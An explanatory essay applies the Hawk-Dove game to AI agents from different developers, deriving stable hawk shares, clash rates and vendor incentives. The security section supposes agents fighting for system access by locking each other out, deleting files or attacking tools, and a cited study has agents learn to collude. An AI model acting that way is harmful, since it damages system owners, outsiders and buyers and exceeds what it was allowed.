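# Hawk-Dove dynamics among AI agents from different developers

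## What is the Hawk-Dove game, and how does it apply to AI agents?

The Hawk-Dove game models a contest between two parties who want the same thing. Each party follows one of two strategies. A hawk presses its claim and fights if the other side resists. A dove shares with another dove and yields to a hawk. Biologists developed the model in the 1970s to explain why animals of the same species seldom fight to the death, and economists and political scientists know essentially the same game as Chicken. The model also applies to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that negotiate, buy, schedule or run commands for their users. When agents from different developers meet over a deal or a shared resource, some give way by default and others push. Researchers can use the game to work out whether such a mixture can last and how much the agents lose by fighting.

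### The payoffs and where they came from

Let V be the value of the contested prize and C the harm to the loser of a fight. Three kinds of meeting are possible.

| Who meets | What happens | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Two hawks | They fight until one is hurt | (V−C)/2 each, on average |
| A hawk and a dove | The dove yields | V to the hawk, 0 to the dove |
| Two doves | They share the prize | V/2 each |

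In a clash, two hawks fight until one is hurt, and each is equally likely to be the one hurt. The winner gains V and the loser loses C, so the average payoff for each is (V−C)/2. If V is 4 and C is 10, a clash leaves each hawk 3 worse off on average, while a hawk that meets a dove gets the full 4 and two doves get 2 each. C is usually assumed to be larger than V, and most of what is interesting about the game depends on that assumption.

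The Hawk-Dove game goes back to Maynard Smith and Price (1973), *The Logic of Animal Conflict*. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer hold off when a rival turns away and exposes its flank. The accepted explanation was that restraint benefits the species. To test whether it could also benefit the individual animal, Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for every pairing of five strategies. One was "Hawk", which always fights with dangerous tactics. The peaceful strategy, called "Mouse" rather than "Dove", retreats at once from a Hawk. A win earned 60 points and a serious injury lost 100. Against a Hawk, another Hawk averaged −19.5 points and a Mouse averaged +19.5, so a Mouse does better than a Hawk in a population of Hawks. The two-strategy table came in Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, which set out the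 "Hawks and Doves" contest with V for the prize and D for the injury. Later writers label the injury C.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Whoever swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. Unlike a fight in the animal contest, a crash hurts both drivers and has no winner, but players rank the four outcomes in the same order in both games, and the strategic reasoning is the same.

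### Stability and growth

Two ideas from evolutionary game theory turn the table into a claim about populations. An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. Write E(I, J) for the payoff to strategy I against strategy J. Then I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J,

E(I, I) > E(J, I), or else E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

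The first part means that a newcomer does worse against the residents than they do against each other. The second part means that if a newcomer does as well as the residents at first, it must do worse than they do once it starts to meet other newcomers.

If C exceeds V, neither pure strategy is stable. A lone hawk among doves earns V while the doves earn V/2, and a lone dove among hawks earns 0 while the hawks earn (V−C)/2, which is negative. A mixture in which hawks make up a share V/C is stable. Maynard Smith and Parker caution that one can show a strategy is stable only against a specified list of alternatives. This matters a good deal for software because someone can always build an agent that was not on the list.

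Replicator dynamics describe how the mixture moves. A strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. If p is the share of hawks, W<sub>H</sub> their average payoff and W̄ the average for everyone,

dp/dt = p(W<sub>H</sub> − W̄).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) traces the equation to work by Taylor and Jonker and by Zeeman in the late 1970s. Its version also divides the right-hand side by the average payoff, W̄. As long as W̄ is positive, this affects how fast the hawks' share changes but not whether it rises or falls. With a prize of 4, a cost of 10 and one hawk in every ten agents, hawks average 3.3 and the whole population averages 1.95, so the hawks' share rises. With six hawks in every ten, hawks average −0.2 and the population averages 0.2, so their share falls.

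The replicator equation doesn't require genes. Jansson (2026) writes in *Modelling cultural evolution* that evolutionary game theory assumes selection pressures in place of rationality. For AI agents, the pressure would come from people and firms, as users drop an agent that keeps losing or a business copies the instructions that won a rival better terms. Software can also do the selecting. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) built selectors that decide each round which of ten openly downloadable models to send into a repeated game. As they put it, "choosing a model is choosing a strategy". A simple selector that learned only from each round's payoff did better than the more elaborate ones but still fell short of the best single model. Selection of this sort shifts the mix of strategies in roughly the direction the replicator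 equation predicts, though it need not follow the equation closely.

### How it differs from the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can cooperate or defect. Defecting pays best whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The game looks a lot like Hawk-Dove, and the two are easy to confuse. This is how a player ranks the outcomes in each:

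| | Hawk-Dove (C > V) | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Press while the other yields (V) | Defect while the other cooperates |
| Second | Both share (V/2) | Both cooperate |
| Third | Yield to a hawk (0) | Both defect |
| Worst | Clash ((V−C)/2) | Cooperate while the other defects |

The bottom two rows trade places between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove, which changes the best strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard argument for defection: it beats cooperation whether the other player cooperates or defects, so a player doesn't need to guess what the other will do. In Hawk-Dove, the best choice depends on the other player. A player does better to press against a dove but yield to a known hawk, since 0 is better than a negative number. The game therefore has two equilibria (pairs of choices that neither side gains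 by changing alone), in which one party presses and the other yields. The Stanford entry on evolutionary games states that there are no equilibria in pure strategies, but that is true only if both parties must play the same strategy.

If yielding to a known hawk is rational, then it is worth being known as a hawk. Maynard Smith and Price noted in 1973 that once animals avoid reckless opponents, an animal can gain by faking recklessness, and its opponents can then gain by calling the bluff. They suggested that an honest signal might be one that no rival can fake, and gave as a possible example the dark fluid that runs down a bull elephant's face during musth, a periodic state of heightened aggression. A hawkish reputation has no such value in a single prisoner's dilemma, because the other side should defect anyway.

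Hawk-Dove becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the prize (V) is worth more than the cost of a fight (C), because a clash is then no longer the worst outcome. In Jansson's version of the dilemma, two firms split a market worth 4. A firm can spend 1 on price cuts or advertising to capture all of its rival's customers. If both do this, each still earns 1, which is more than the 0 left to a firm that holds back alone, so neither has reason to yield. Competition between AI agents is only sometimes Hawk-Dove, so one has to check what a fight costs before applying the model.

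Much of the experimental work on language models uses the prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports seven tournaments of the repeated version with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, totaling almost 32,000 decisions. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tests models against classical strategies in the same game, in matches of 50 rounds or of uncertain length. Chicken appears less often, usually as one of several games. It is one of five in the study by Mammadli and colleagues, and *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes an ordinary and a high-stakes version among many other games.

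Some evidence from the prisoner's dilemma carries over to Hawk-Dove. In both games, a player gains by exploiting a partner who won't resist, so a model that defects against a reliable cooperator gives some evidence of how willing it is to act aggressively. Its replies to aggression are a poor guide to how it should play Hawk-Dove, because meeting defection with defection limits the damage in a single prisoner's dilemma, while meeting aggression with aggression in Hawk-Dove produces a clash, the worst outcome. A model could therefore score well in a prisoner's dilemma tournament by retaliating every time, and we couldn't tell from its score whether it can back down when that is the better move. Repeated play makes the games somewhat more alike, because punishing an aggressor now can lead to better results later in either one.

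### Markets and security

In a market, the prize is the surplus S that a buyer's agent and a seller's agent together gain by trading instead of walking away. Two doves split it evenly. A hawk that meets a dove takes the larger part and leaves the dove an amount f. Two hawks make incompatible demands, so the deal fails and each gets nothing. Subtracting f from every payoff matches this to the table without changing how the strategies compare, and gives V = S − 2f and C = S. If S is 100 tokens and f is 30, then V is 40 and C is 100. When two hawks meet, each ends up 30 tokens worse off than if it had yielded.

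V is thus only the disputed part of the surplus, and C is the whole surplus. When a deal fails, both sides bear the loss, whereas in the animal contest it falls on one of them by chance, but the average loss is the same. The loss falls on the buyer and seller whom the agents represent, and a developer suffers only if those customers take their business elsewhere. If a hawk is so greedy that it leaves the other side nothing, f is zero and V equals C, so the dove has no reason to yield because it gets nothing either way.

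Hawk-Dove describes a negotiation only if the yielding side has a chance to revise its claim. In the Nash demand game, one of the negotiation games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, two players simultaneously claim shares of 100 tokens, and both get zero if the claims add up to more than 100. A dove that asks for 50 and meets a hawk that asks for 70 gets nothing, just as a second hawk would.

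In security, two agents compete for access to a system, such as an administrator account or a cluster of computers that only one of them can use fully. V is what sole access is worth to whoever the winning agent works for. In a clash, the agents retaliate against each other by locking each other out, deleting files or attacking tools, and C is the damage. Both agents bear some of it, but so do the system's owner and everyone else who depends on the system, and the payoff table leaves out their losses. This omission seems to me the weakest point in applying the game to security.

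The loss from fighting that the two agents take into account can be far smaller than the harm they do. If that loss is less than V, the value of what they are competing for, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both will play Hawk.

The table also assumes that neither side moves first, but in an intrusion one side often does. Maynard Smith and Price concluded that if the chance of a single dangerous move causing serious injury rose from 0.10 to 0.90, pre-emptive strikes would have the advantage and Hawk would become stable. They found that the same would happen if retreating unhurt were penalized as heavily as a serious injury. An agent that can disable its rival with one command, or that loses everything by backing off, is closer to those cases than to the standard game.

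Experiments in this area use simplified games. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, two agents choose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. The game lasts at most ten periods and ends as soon as either agent attacks. This design captures the decision to strike first, but it leaves no later period for retaliation, so the agents can clash only by attacking at the same time.

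### Default dispositions

In the theory, hawks and doves are fixed types, but the same language model can bargain hard for one user and give in for the next. Its default disposition is how readily it presses or yields when its user hasn't told it how hard to bargain.

Training sets a model's initial disposition in negotiations, even if the developer didn't have bargaining in mind. If human raters reward agreeable answers, for example, the model may well be agreeable when it negotiates too. The business that deploys the model can then shift this disposition with a system prompt, which is text the model receives before every conversation. The prompt might tell the model never to accept a first offer. Finally, the user can ask for a tougher or softer line in a particular case.

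Developers publish rules for what happens when these layers conflict. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a chain of command that ranks the platform's instructions first, then those of the developer who builds on the model, then the user's. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives an example of each. The model should refuse to help with a bomb no matter who asks, but a user's request for a roast should generally outrank the default against abuse. Firmness over a price seems to belong with the defaults. These documents record what the company intends, and a model can behave differently. The developer's name is also an unreliable guide to a model's disposition, because in tests by Mammadli and colleagues one Granite model dared in 96% of its Chicken rounds while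 two others from the same family never did.

Because instructions can override a model's default strategy, selection acts on prompts as well as on models. Animal strategies change over generations, but a business can turn its agent from a dove into a hawk by editing a sentence in the prompt. It has a reason to do so whenever it expects to meet doves, because a hawk gets V against a dove, while another dove would get V/2.

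## Which mix of hawks and doves is stable, and how often does it fight?

Each business that switches its agent from dove to hawk leaves the others fewer doves to exploit and more hawks to face, until another switch would bring no benefit. If a fight does more harm (C) than the prize is worth (V), switching stops when hawks make up a share V/C of the population. This ratio also determines how often agents fight and how much they lose.

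### The stable share

Suppose that a share p of the agents are hawks and that agents meet at random. A hawk then meets another hawk with probability p and a dove with probability 1 − p, so its average payoff is

W<sub>H</sub> = p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V.

A dove gets nothing from hawks and V/2 from other doves:

W<sub>D</sub> = (1 − p)V/2.

The difference between them is

W<sub>H</sub> − W<sub>D</sub> = (V − Cp)/2.

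Before counting injuries, pressing gains an agent V/2 on average against any opponent. Against a dove, it gets the whole prize instead of half, and against a hawk, it gets an even chance of the prize instead of nothing. But pressing against a hawk also brings an even chance of injury, which lowers the agent's expected payoff by C/2. The gain and the expected loss balance when the share of hawks, p, equals V/C.

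If V is 2 and C is 10, the balance point is 20% hawks. At 10% hawks, a hawk earns 0.5 more than a dove and hawks spread. At 30%, it earns 0.5 less and they decline. Galanthay, Křivan and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution of Aggression in Consumer-Resource Models*, write the replicator equation for this game as

dp/dt = ½(V − Cp)p(1 − p),

where only V − Cp can change sign, so the population moves toward V/C from either side. The result doesn't depend on this particular equation. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, show that any continuous process in which the better-paid strategy gains ground ends at V/C, provided that both strategies are present at the start. That is useful for AI agents, since nobody knows exactly how users and firms will copy what works.

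At V/C, hawks and doves earn the same, so no single firm has a reason to keep the agent it has. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) classes the mix as "structurally exposed" because, with slightly too many hawks, playing dove is strictly better than copying the mix. The mix can still be evolutionarily stable, because firms' reactions push the share of hawks back toward V/C. In a real market, that share would probably fluctuate around V/C.

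If V is greater than C, V − Cp is positive for every p, so hawks take over. An all-hawk population is then evolutionarily stable, because hawks earn (V − C)/2 against each other and a lone dove earns 0. When V equals C, hawks and doves both earn 0 against hawks, but an all-hawk population is still stable because a hawk earns V against a dove, while another dove earns only V/2.

Oprea, Henwood and Friedman also tested the prediction on students, usually 12 to a session. The prize was 12 points, the cost of a fight was 18 and every player received a base payment of 3, so the theory predicted two-thirds hawks. Players could switch strategy whenever they liked during two-minute periods. When everyone played against everyone else, the share of hawks started near a half, rose quickly and settled close to the prediction. At the predicted mix a player should average 5 points, compared with 9 if everyone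 played dove, but no player could do better by switching alone.

Earlier experiments, in which players chose in separate rounds, gave less consistent results. Oprea and colleagues cite one with up to 70 rounds that found no convergence in a single population. If people need that many adjustments, a market in which firms revise their agents' instructions once a month could be far from V/C for years.

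### How often the agents fight

Two agents that meet at random are both hawks with probability p × p, so at the stable mix the clash rate is (V/C)². Each clash costs the loser C. The expected loss per meeting is therefore

(V/C)² × C = V²/C,

or V²/2C for each of the two agents. *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) has the same quantity in a more general form: the average cost per individual is half the cost of a fight times the square of the hawk share. Doves would earn V/2 each if they had the population to themselves, so the average payoff at the stable mix is V/2 − V²/2C.

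The table below shows how the outcome changes with the cost of a fight when the prize is 2. In every row, each member of an all-dove population would earn 1.0.

| Cost of a fight (C) | Hawks | Meetings that end in a clash | Loss per meeting | Payoff per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 0.5 |

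Lowering C makes the agents worse off until C falls to V. Reducing C from 10 to 4 cuts the loss per fight by 60%, but fights become more than six times as frequent, so the total loss is two and a half times as large. The total loss peaks when C equals V, where it equals the full value of the prize. Below that point, lowering C helps the agents, because they are all hawks already and can't fight more often.

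This is a problem for anyone who runs a platform, because many sensible safeguards make fights less damaging. Backups and quick recovery limit the harm when two agents sabotage each other, and a chance to reopen failed talks makes a breakdown less harmful. If C drops from 10 to 4 while only 20% of agents are hawks, the loss per meeting at first falls from 0.4 to 0.16. It climbs to 1.0 only later, as firms notice that playing hawk has become safer, so a platform that measured the effect in the first week would miss the increase.

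In the earlier market example, V was 40 tokens and C was 100. The stable mix is therefore 40% hawks, 16% of deals fail, and the average loss is 16 tokens per meeting. If hawks leave a dove only 10 tokens instead of 30, V rises to 80, the stable mix becomes 80% hawks, and 64% of deals fail. The average loss grows with the square of V, so doubling V quadruples the loss.

### Harm to outsiders

Suppose each clash also does harm E to outsiders, such as the other users of a server that two agents are fighting over. At the stable mix, outsiders lose an average of (V/C)²E per meeting. If V is 2, C is 10 and E is 50, they lose 2 per meeting, five times what the agents lose. If C falls to 4 and E stays the same, they lose 12.5.

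This harm doesn't affect the agents' incentives because E appears in neither W<sub>H</sub> nor W<sub>D</sub>. However large E is, the stable share of hawks is still V/C. A few well-meaning owners can't change that share either. Hawks and doves have the same expected payoff at the stable mix, so an owner can turn a hawk into a dove without losing anything, and this spares outsiders an expected harm of (V/C)E in every meeting the agent enters. But the switch leaves the population slightly short of hawks, which makes the hawk's payoff slightly higher than the dove's, and someone else's agent becomes a hawk instead.

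If the agents' owners have to pay for the harm to outsiders, the cost of a fight becomes C + E and the stable share of hawks falls to V/(C + E). In the example, hawks fall from 20% to about 3%, and the total loss per meeting, including the harm to outsiders, falls from 2.4 to about 0.07. This assumes that someone can trace the damage to the agents that caused it and that their owners can afford to pay.

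### A mixed population or a mixed strategy

A population can press 20% of the time in two ways. One agent in five might always press while the rest always yield, or every agent might have a 20% chance of pressing in each meeting, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. In a large population with random meetings, both arrangements produce the same clash rate and the same average payoff, and the basic theory doesn't determine which will emerge.

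Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Pure versus mixed strategists*, argued that natural selection distinguishes in subtle ways between individuals that always play the same strategy and individuals that randomize. Orzack and Hines (2005), in *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, simulated finite populations and found that a single randomizing strategy took over much less often than earlier work had reported. The outcome depended on population size, the type of competition and the strategies present at the start.

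*Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers, 2026) explains why randomizers, which press with probability V/C, tend to increase in a population that also contains pure hawks and pure doves. In the paper's model, two individuals meet at random and one replaces the other, with better odds for the one whose strategy is earning more. Selection soon brings the overall rate of pressing to V/C, where all three types earn the same. Chance replacements then move the rate away from V/C and selection brings it back. On average, each correction leaves slightly more randomizers than before.

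This gives randomizers an advantage but doesn't guarantee that they take over. In large populations, their chance of doing so stops depending on population size. When C is 2V and each type makes up a third of the population, the formula that Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers derive gives randomizers about a 51% chance of taking over, compared with 33% by luck alone. If they don't take over, they die out and leave a mixture of pure hawks and pure doves, which can last for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

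The arrival of new types also favors randomizers. A single randomizer has a small chance of taking over a population of pure types, whereas a few pure hawks and doves have almost no chance of displacing randomizers. Nunn and colleagues therefore expect randomizers to dominate large populations in the long run if these are the only three types. This expectation is weaker when agents can choose any rate of pressing. If a group of pure hawks is already established, the other agents are only weakly driven toward a rate of V/C, and the population can remain split between hawks and agents that mostly yield.

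The pull toward V/C also depends on how often new strategies appear. Tarnita, Antal and Nowak (2009), in *Mutation–selection equilibrium in games with mixed strategies*, studied populations in which payoffs have only a weak effect on success and each new variant presses at a rate chosen at random. Let μ be the average number of new variants per generation. The most common strategy presses with probability

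(V/C)(1 + μ/2) − μ/4,

or the nearest possible value if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. When new variants are rare, that is V/C. With a prize of 2, a cost of 10 and more than about 1.3 new variants per generation, it is pure dove. A steady supply of random newcomers means that a typical opponent presses about half the time, which is too often for pressing to pay when fights are this costly. When V/C is above a half, the same effect favors pure hawk. Strategies may turn over quickly in a market for AI agents, though firms presumably don't choose them at random.

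The two arrangements would affect the companies that sell agents differently. If the types are pure, one vendor's agent always presses and another's always yields, and both customers and opponents know how each product behaves. An agent that can recognize the products will press against the soft one and yield to the firm one, which helps the firm vendor and hurts its rival. The V/C result then no longer applies, because opponents are no longer anonymous.

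If every vendor's agent randomizes, an opponent learns nothing useful from recognizing the product. However, the customer gets an agent that takes a hard line in one negotiation out of five for no reason related to the deal. Its average result is as good as any other agent's, but that may not reassure a customer who uses it once and loses the deal, so I doubt that many companies would advertise the randomizing.

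Language models can vary their answers from one run to the next, so randomizing is technically easy. The little evidence mentioned so far, from the Granite models that played Chicken, suggests they are closer to pure types. Whether a model randomizes also depends on what counts as an agent. If a fifth of a vendor's customers instruct its model to bargain hard, the model looks like a randomizer across all its deployments, even though each customer's agent is a pure hawk or a pure dove.

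### Random meetings and equal strength

The V/C result assumes that any agent is equally likely to meet any other. *Pattern Formation in Agent-Based and PDE Models for Evolutionary Games* (2025) drops this assumption and models hawks and doves that move through space toward places where they would earn more. Under some conditions they form patches in which the local mix differs from the one random meetings would produce. Online agents have no location, but their users can leave a platform where hawks are common, which might have a similar effect.

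Many markets also have two sides, and if buyers' agents meet only sellers' agents, a hawk share of V/C on each side is unstable. A slight excess of hawks among the buyers makes yielding more attractive to the sellers, which makes pressing more attractive to the buyers, and in theory one side ends up all hawks and the other all doves. When Oprea, Henwood and Friedman divided the same students into two such groups without telling them, play moved clearly in that direction. Such a split means fewer fights, but the hawks' side gets nearly everything. The V/C result therefore applies better to agents that compete for the same resource than to buyers and sellers.

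Agents may also know something about their opponents. *Eavesdropping and animal conflict* (Johnstone, 2001) adds bystanders that watch other animals' fights and adjust how they treat the contestants. In this model, some eavesdropping is worthwhile whenever the harm from losing a fight exceeds the value of the prize. A public record of past negotiations would give AI agents the same opportunity. Winning in front of an audience could then be worth more than V, because later opponents may yield, making pressing more attractive than the basic formula implies.

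The game also assumes that hawks are evenly matched. *Hawks, doves, and mixed-symmetry games* distinguishes contests in which individuals ignore differences in size from those in which they know who is larger. If nobody can tell who is stronger, each agent still has an even chance of winning on average, and the stable share of hawks is still V/C. If they can tell, the stronger agent may gain by fighting even an opponent that is certain to play hawk. If it wins with probability w, its expected payoff from a fight is wV − (1 − w)C, which is positive when w is greater than C/(V + C). For a prize of 2, its chance of winning must be above about 83% if the cost is 10, or about 67% if the cost is 4. Between AI agents, the advantage might come from greater computing power or wider access to the disputed system.

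Small populations can also favor hawks. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games*, point out that a hawk never earns less than its opponent, which matters more when there are few competitors. With a prize of 3 and a cost of 10, they found that a lone hawk spreads more easily than it would by chance in populations of fewer than about 13, a relevant size if only a few vendors compete.

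### When the prize and the cost change

Galanthay, Křivan and colleagues note that V and C are hard to measure even in animals. These values can also change. In one of their models, the prize is a food supply that the population depletes. When food is plentiful and few animals die from causes other than fighting, the model can have two stable outcomes. In one, a large population keeps food scarce, so the prize is small and hawks remain a minority. In the other, all the animals are hawks, and deaths from fighting keep their numbers so low that food stays abundant and the prize stays large. Populations that start larger and with more hawks tend to reach the all-hawk outcome. If AI agents competed similarly for a shared pool of computing time, predicting the final mix would require knowing how aggressive the agents were at the start, as well as the current prize and cost.

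Galanthay and colleagues then made the model more realistic by letting animals forage alone and by counting the time they lose in fights. Doves died out when fights were short but coexisted with hawks when fights were longer. In some conditions, a richer environment led to fewer hawks, whereas the basic formula predicts more hawks whenever the prize grows.

The cost of a fight can evolve as well. Király, Varga and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionarily stable payoff matrix in hawk–dove games*, gave each individual two traits that selection could change: how often it plays hawk, and a fighting ability that affects both its chance of winning and the injury it suffers if it loses. They expected that selection might gradually make fights less harmful. Instead, they found that if behavior adapts much faster than fighting ability, the population keeps returning to

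hawk share × cost of losing = V.

Fights become rarer as they become more dangerous. Selection has no general tendency to make fights milder. Király and colleagues give one example in which it pushes the cost of losing to a local maximum and another in which it pushes it to a local minimum. The share of hawks times the cost of losing stays constant, and equals what a hawk would expect to lose per meeting if it lost every fight. The population's actual loss per meeting is V times the share of hawks, so it falls as fights become more dangerous.

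For AI agents, the model's weak point is its assumption that behavior adapts faster than fighting ability. A software update could give every agent a more destructive way to retaliate overnight, while their instructions for when to fight stay the same. Suppose the prize is 2 and the cost of a fight jumps from 4 to 10 while half the agents are still hawks. A quarter of meetings still end in a fight, but the loss per meeting rises from 1.0 to 2.5. The average agent then earns −0.25, less than if it had stayed out of the contest. The loss falls to 0.4 once firms adjust their agents' behavior, but until then every fight also harms outsiders.

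## What changes when a few developers supply all the agents?

The V/C result assumes many independent owners, each of whom adjusts one agent. If a few developers supply all the agents, one developer's decision can change the behavior of much of the population, and an agent will often face a copy of itself. Whether this leads to more or less fighting depends on what the developers are trying to achieve and whether an agent can tell which developer supplied its opponent.

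### What takes the place of natural selection

The mix of hawks and doves can change when agents learn during a deployment, when operators (the businesses that run agents) choose a model for each task, when developers retune their models, or when users switch products.

Learning within a deployment is probably the fastest, since an agent that keeps notes can change its approach from one deal to the next. An operator can also automate changes to the prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), all the agents in a simulated market share one prompt. After each round of simulations, another language model reads the complete market records and rewrites the prompt to improve its general strategic advice. This process favors whatever works for the agents as a group, and here they learned to collude.

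Choosing a model for each task can be almost as fast, but cost and quality usually drive the choice. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models a contractor that picks a language model and decides how much text to pay for. When the contractor's share of the proceeds rises past a threshold, its best choice switches to a different model. If one of the two models bargains harder, a small change in pay could replace a dove with a hawk, even if no one considered bargaining. Operators may also choose strategically. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) treats the choice as a game in which two people each pick a delegate from the available models, so each person's best choice depends on the other's.

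Retuning a model takes longer, and it rewards whatever the developer measures in training. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training a small model to protect its user's strategic interests while sharing the information a task requires. An agent trained this way might be harder to exploit but no quicker to press a claim. Training on human approval rewards agreeableness instead.

Users will probably react slowest, because they have to notice that another product gets better results. Users reward a vendor for doing better than its rivals, while a developer that tests only its own product may reward good results for its customers whether or not rivals do better. This difference matters a great deal in Hawk-Dove.

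### Agents that meet their own copies

Online advertisers already delegate their bidding to a few platforms, and one platform may bid for several advertisers who want the same ad slot. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a model in which a few providers instruct many clients. Clients meet at random and can't see which provider advises the other side. Each provider tries to maximize its own clients' total payoff.

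The same approach works for Hawk-Dove. Let u(p, q) be the average payoff to an agent that presses with probability p against an opponent that presses with probability q. Adding up the four possible outcomes gives

u(p, q) = (V/2)(1 + p − q) − (C/2)pq.

The first part is the agent's expected share of the prize, which grows if it presses more often than its opponent. The second is its expected injury.

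Now suppose that a vendor has a share s of the market and that all its rivals' agents press with probability q. Its agents meet copies of themselves with probability s, so their average payoff is

s·u(p, p) + (1 − s)·u(p, q).

If the vendor raises p slightly, this average changes at the rate

(1 − s)(V − Cq)/2 − sCp.

The first term is the usual gain from pressing against other vendors' agents. The second is the harm the vendor's agents do to one another. When two copies meet, pressing more often can't raise their combined share of the prize, because one customer's gain is the other's loss, but it makes a clash more likely.

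With n equal vendors, s is 1/n. Setting the rate of change to zero, with every vendor making the same choice, gives

p = (V/C)(n − 1)/(n + 1).

If V/C is 20%, agents never press when a single vendor supplies them all. They press 6.7% of the time with two vendors, 13.3% with five and 16.4% with ten. With two vendors, agents clash in 0.4% of meetings, compared with 4% at the usual stable mix.

When two vendors differ in size, the larger one's agents press less often. With shares of 60% and 40%, the larger vendor's agents press 2.2% of the time and the smaller vendor's 13.3%, and the average is again 6.7%. The average depends on the number of vendors and not on how they divide the market, as long as every vendor's best rate lies somewhere between always yielding and always pressing. Once the larger of two vendors has two-thirds of the market, its agents stop pressing altogether. If its rival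 had only 10% of the market, the rival's agents would press 90% of the time because they rarely meet each other.

As a result, the larger vendor's customers do worse than the smaller vendor's. With a prize of 2 and a cost of 10, they average 0.95 per meeting in the 60/40 market, compared with 1.02. Shaki and colleagues find the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma where one provider has 90% of the clients and the other has 10%. The large provider tells its clients to cooperate because they mostly meet each other, while the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3, and the small provider's average −0.4.

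These effects occur only when copies meet. Shaki and colleagues prove that if each provider serves only one side, such as buyers or sellers, outcomes match those of the ordinary game. They also assume that clients know which side they are on, so a provider serving both sides could have its buyers' agents play hawk and its sellers' agents play dove. This would prevent clashes between copies without making every agent a dove.

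The vendor must also control how its agents behave. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which results still varied substantially from person to person after people delegated the task. If a vendor has 60% of the market but half its customers write their own bargaining instructions, it sets the behavior of only 30% of the agents, and its incentive for restraint shrinks accordingly.

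Finally, the developer has to anticipate that its copies will change together. If it tests each new version against a fixed sample of current agents, the test leaves out the extra clashes between copies of the new version. Playing hawk slightly more often will then seem to improve its payoff as long as the share of hawks in the sample is below V/C. If every developer tests this way and keeps updating its sample, the population still ends up at V/C.

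Restraint among copies isn't always good for outsiders. When sellers' agents avoid undercutting each other, they spare their owners a price war, but buyers pay higher prices. The collusion in the shared-prompt experiment is an extreme case, because every agent in the market had the same prompt.

### When users move to the better vendor

Suppose instead that users move to whichever of two vendors gets better results. One vendor's agents press with probability p, the other's press with probability q, and a is the average across the whole market. The gap between their customers' payoffs is

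(p − q)/2 × (V − C·a).

The more hawkish vendor therefore does better and gains users until the average reaches V/C. In the 60/40 market, the smaller vendor does better by 0.07. Both vendors press less than 20% of the time, so if neither changes its agents, the smaller one eventually takes the whole market.

The two objectives lead to different outcomes because a more aggressive vendor harms its rivals' customers as much as its own. Meetings are random, so both groups run into its agents equally often. A vendor that wants the best average for its customers counts every clash between its own copies as a loss, but this harm cancels out when users compare the two vendors. The comparison then depends only on the advantage of pressing, which is positive until hawks make up V/C of the market.

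A vendor that presses at exactly V/C can't be beaten. If a rival with market share s presses at some other rate p, the rival's customers do worse by

(Cs/2)(p − V/C)².

Vendors that fear losing users therefore have reason to move to V/C, even though this leaves all their customers worse off. In the example, the average payoff falls from 0.98 to 0.8, and the loss from fighting becomes nine times as large.

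This pressure depends on users noticing the difference. Results in the 60/40 market vary so much between meetings that a user would need about 650 meetings with each vendor's agent before a gap of 0.07 reached two standard errors, a common threshold for telling a real difference from chance. A household wouldn't notice the gap, but a large purchasing department or a review site might. Markets where professional buyers can switch easily should therefore come closer to V/C than markets where customers are tied to one vendor and can't compare results.

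### Hawk-Dove between relatives

Biologists met the problem of copies in the 1970s, when they asked how animals should fight if their opponents are often relatives. The economist Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, explains two ways to account for family ties. Inclusive fitness adds the relative's payoff to the animal's own, weighted by their relatedness r. Personal fitness counts only the animal's own payoff but allows for the chance r that its opponent plays the same strategy:

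r·u(p, p) + (1 − r)·u(p, q).

Grafen proposed the second measure in 1979, after showing with a Hawk-Dove example that inclusive fitness can give the wrong answer. Hines and Maynard Smith accepted his argument the same year and gave the measure its name. It has the same form as the average payoff of a vendor's customers, with relatedness in place of market share. The vendor only has to recognize that its agents will sometimes face opponents that behave as they do; it needn't care about anyone else's customers or about fairness among its own. Alger (2023), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, reports that when opponents can't see each other's preferences, evolution favors individuals who weigh their options this way, with a weight equal to r.

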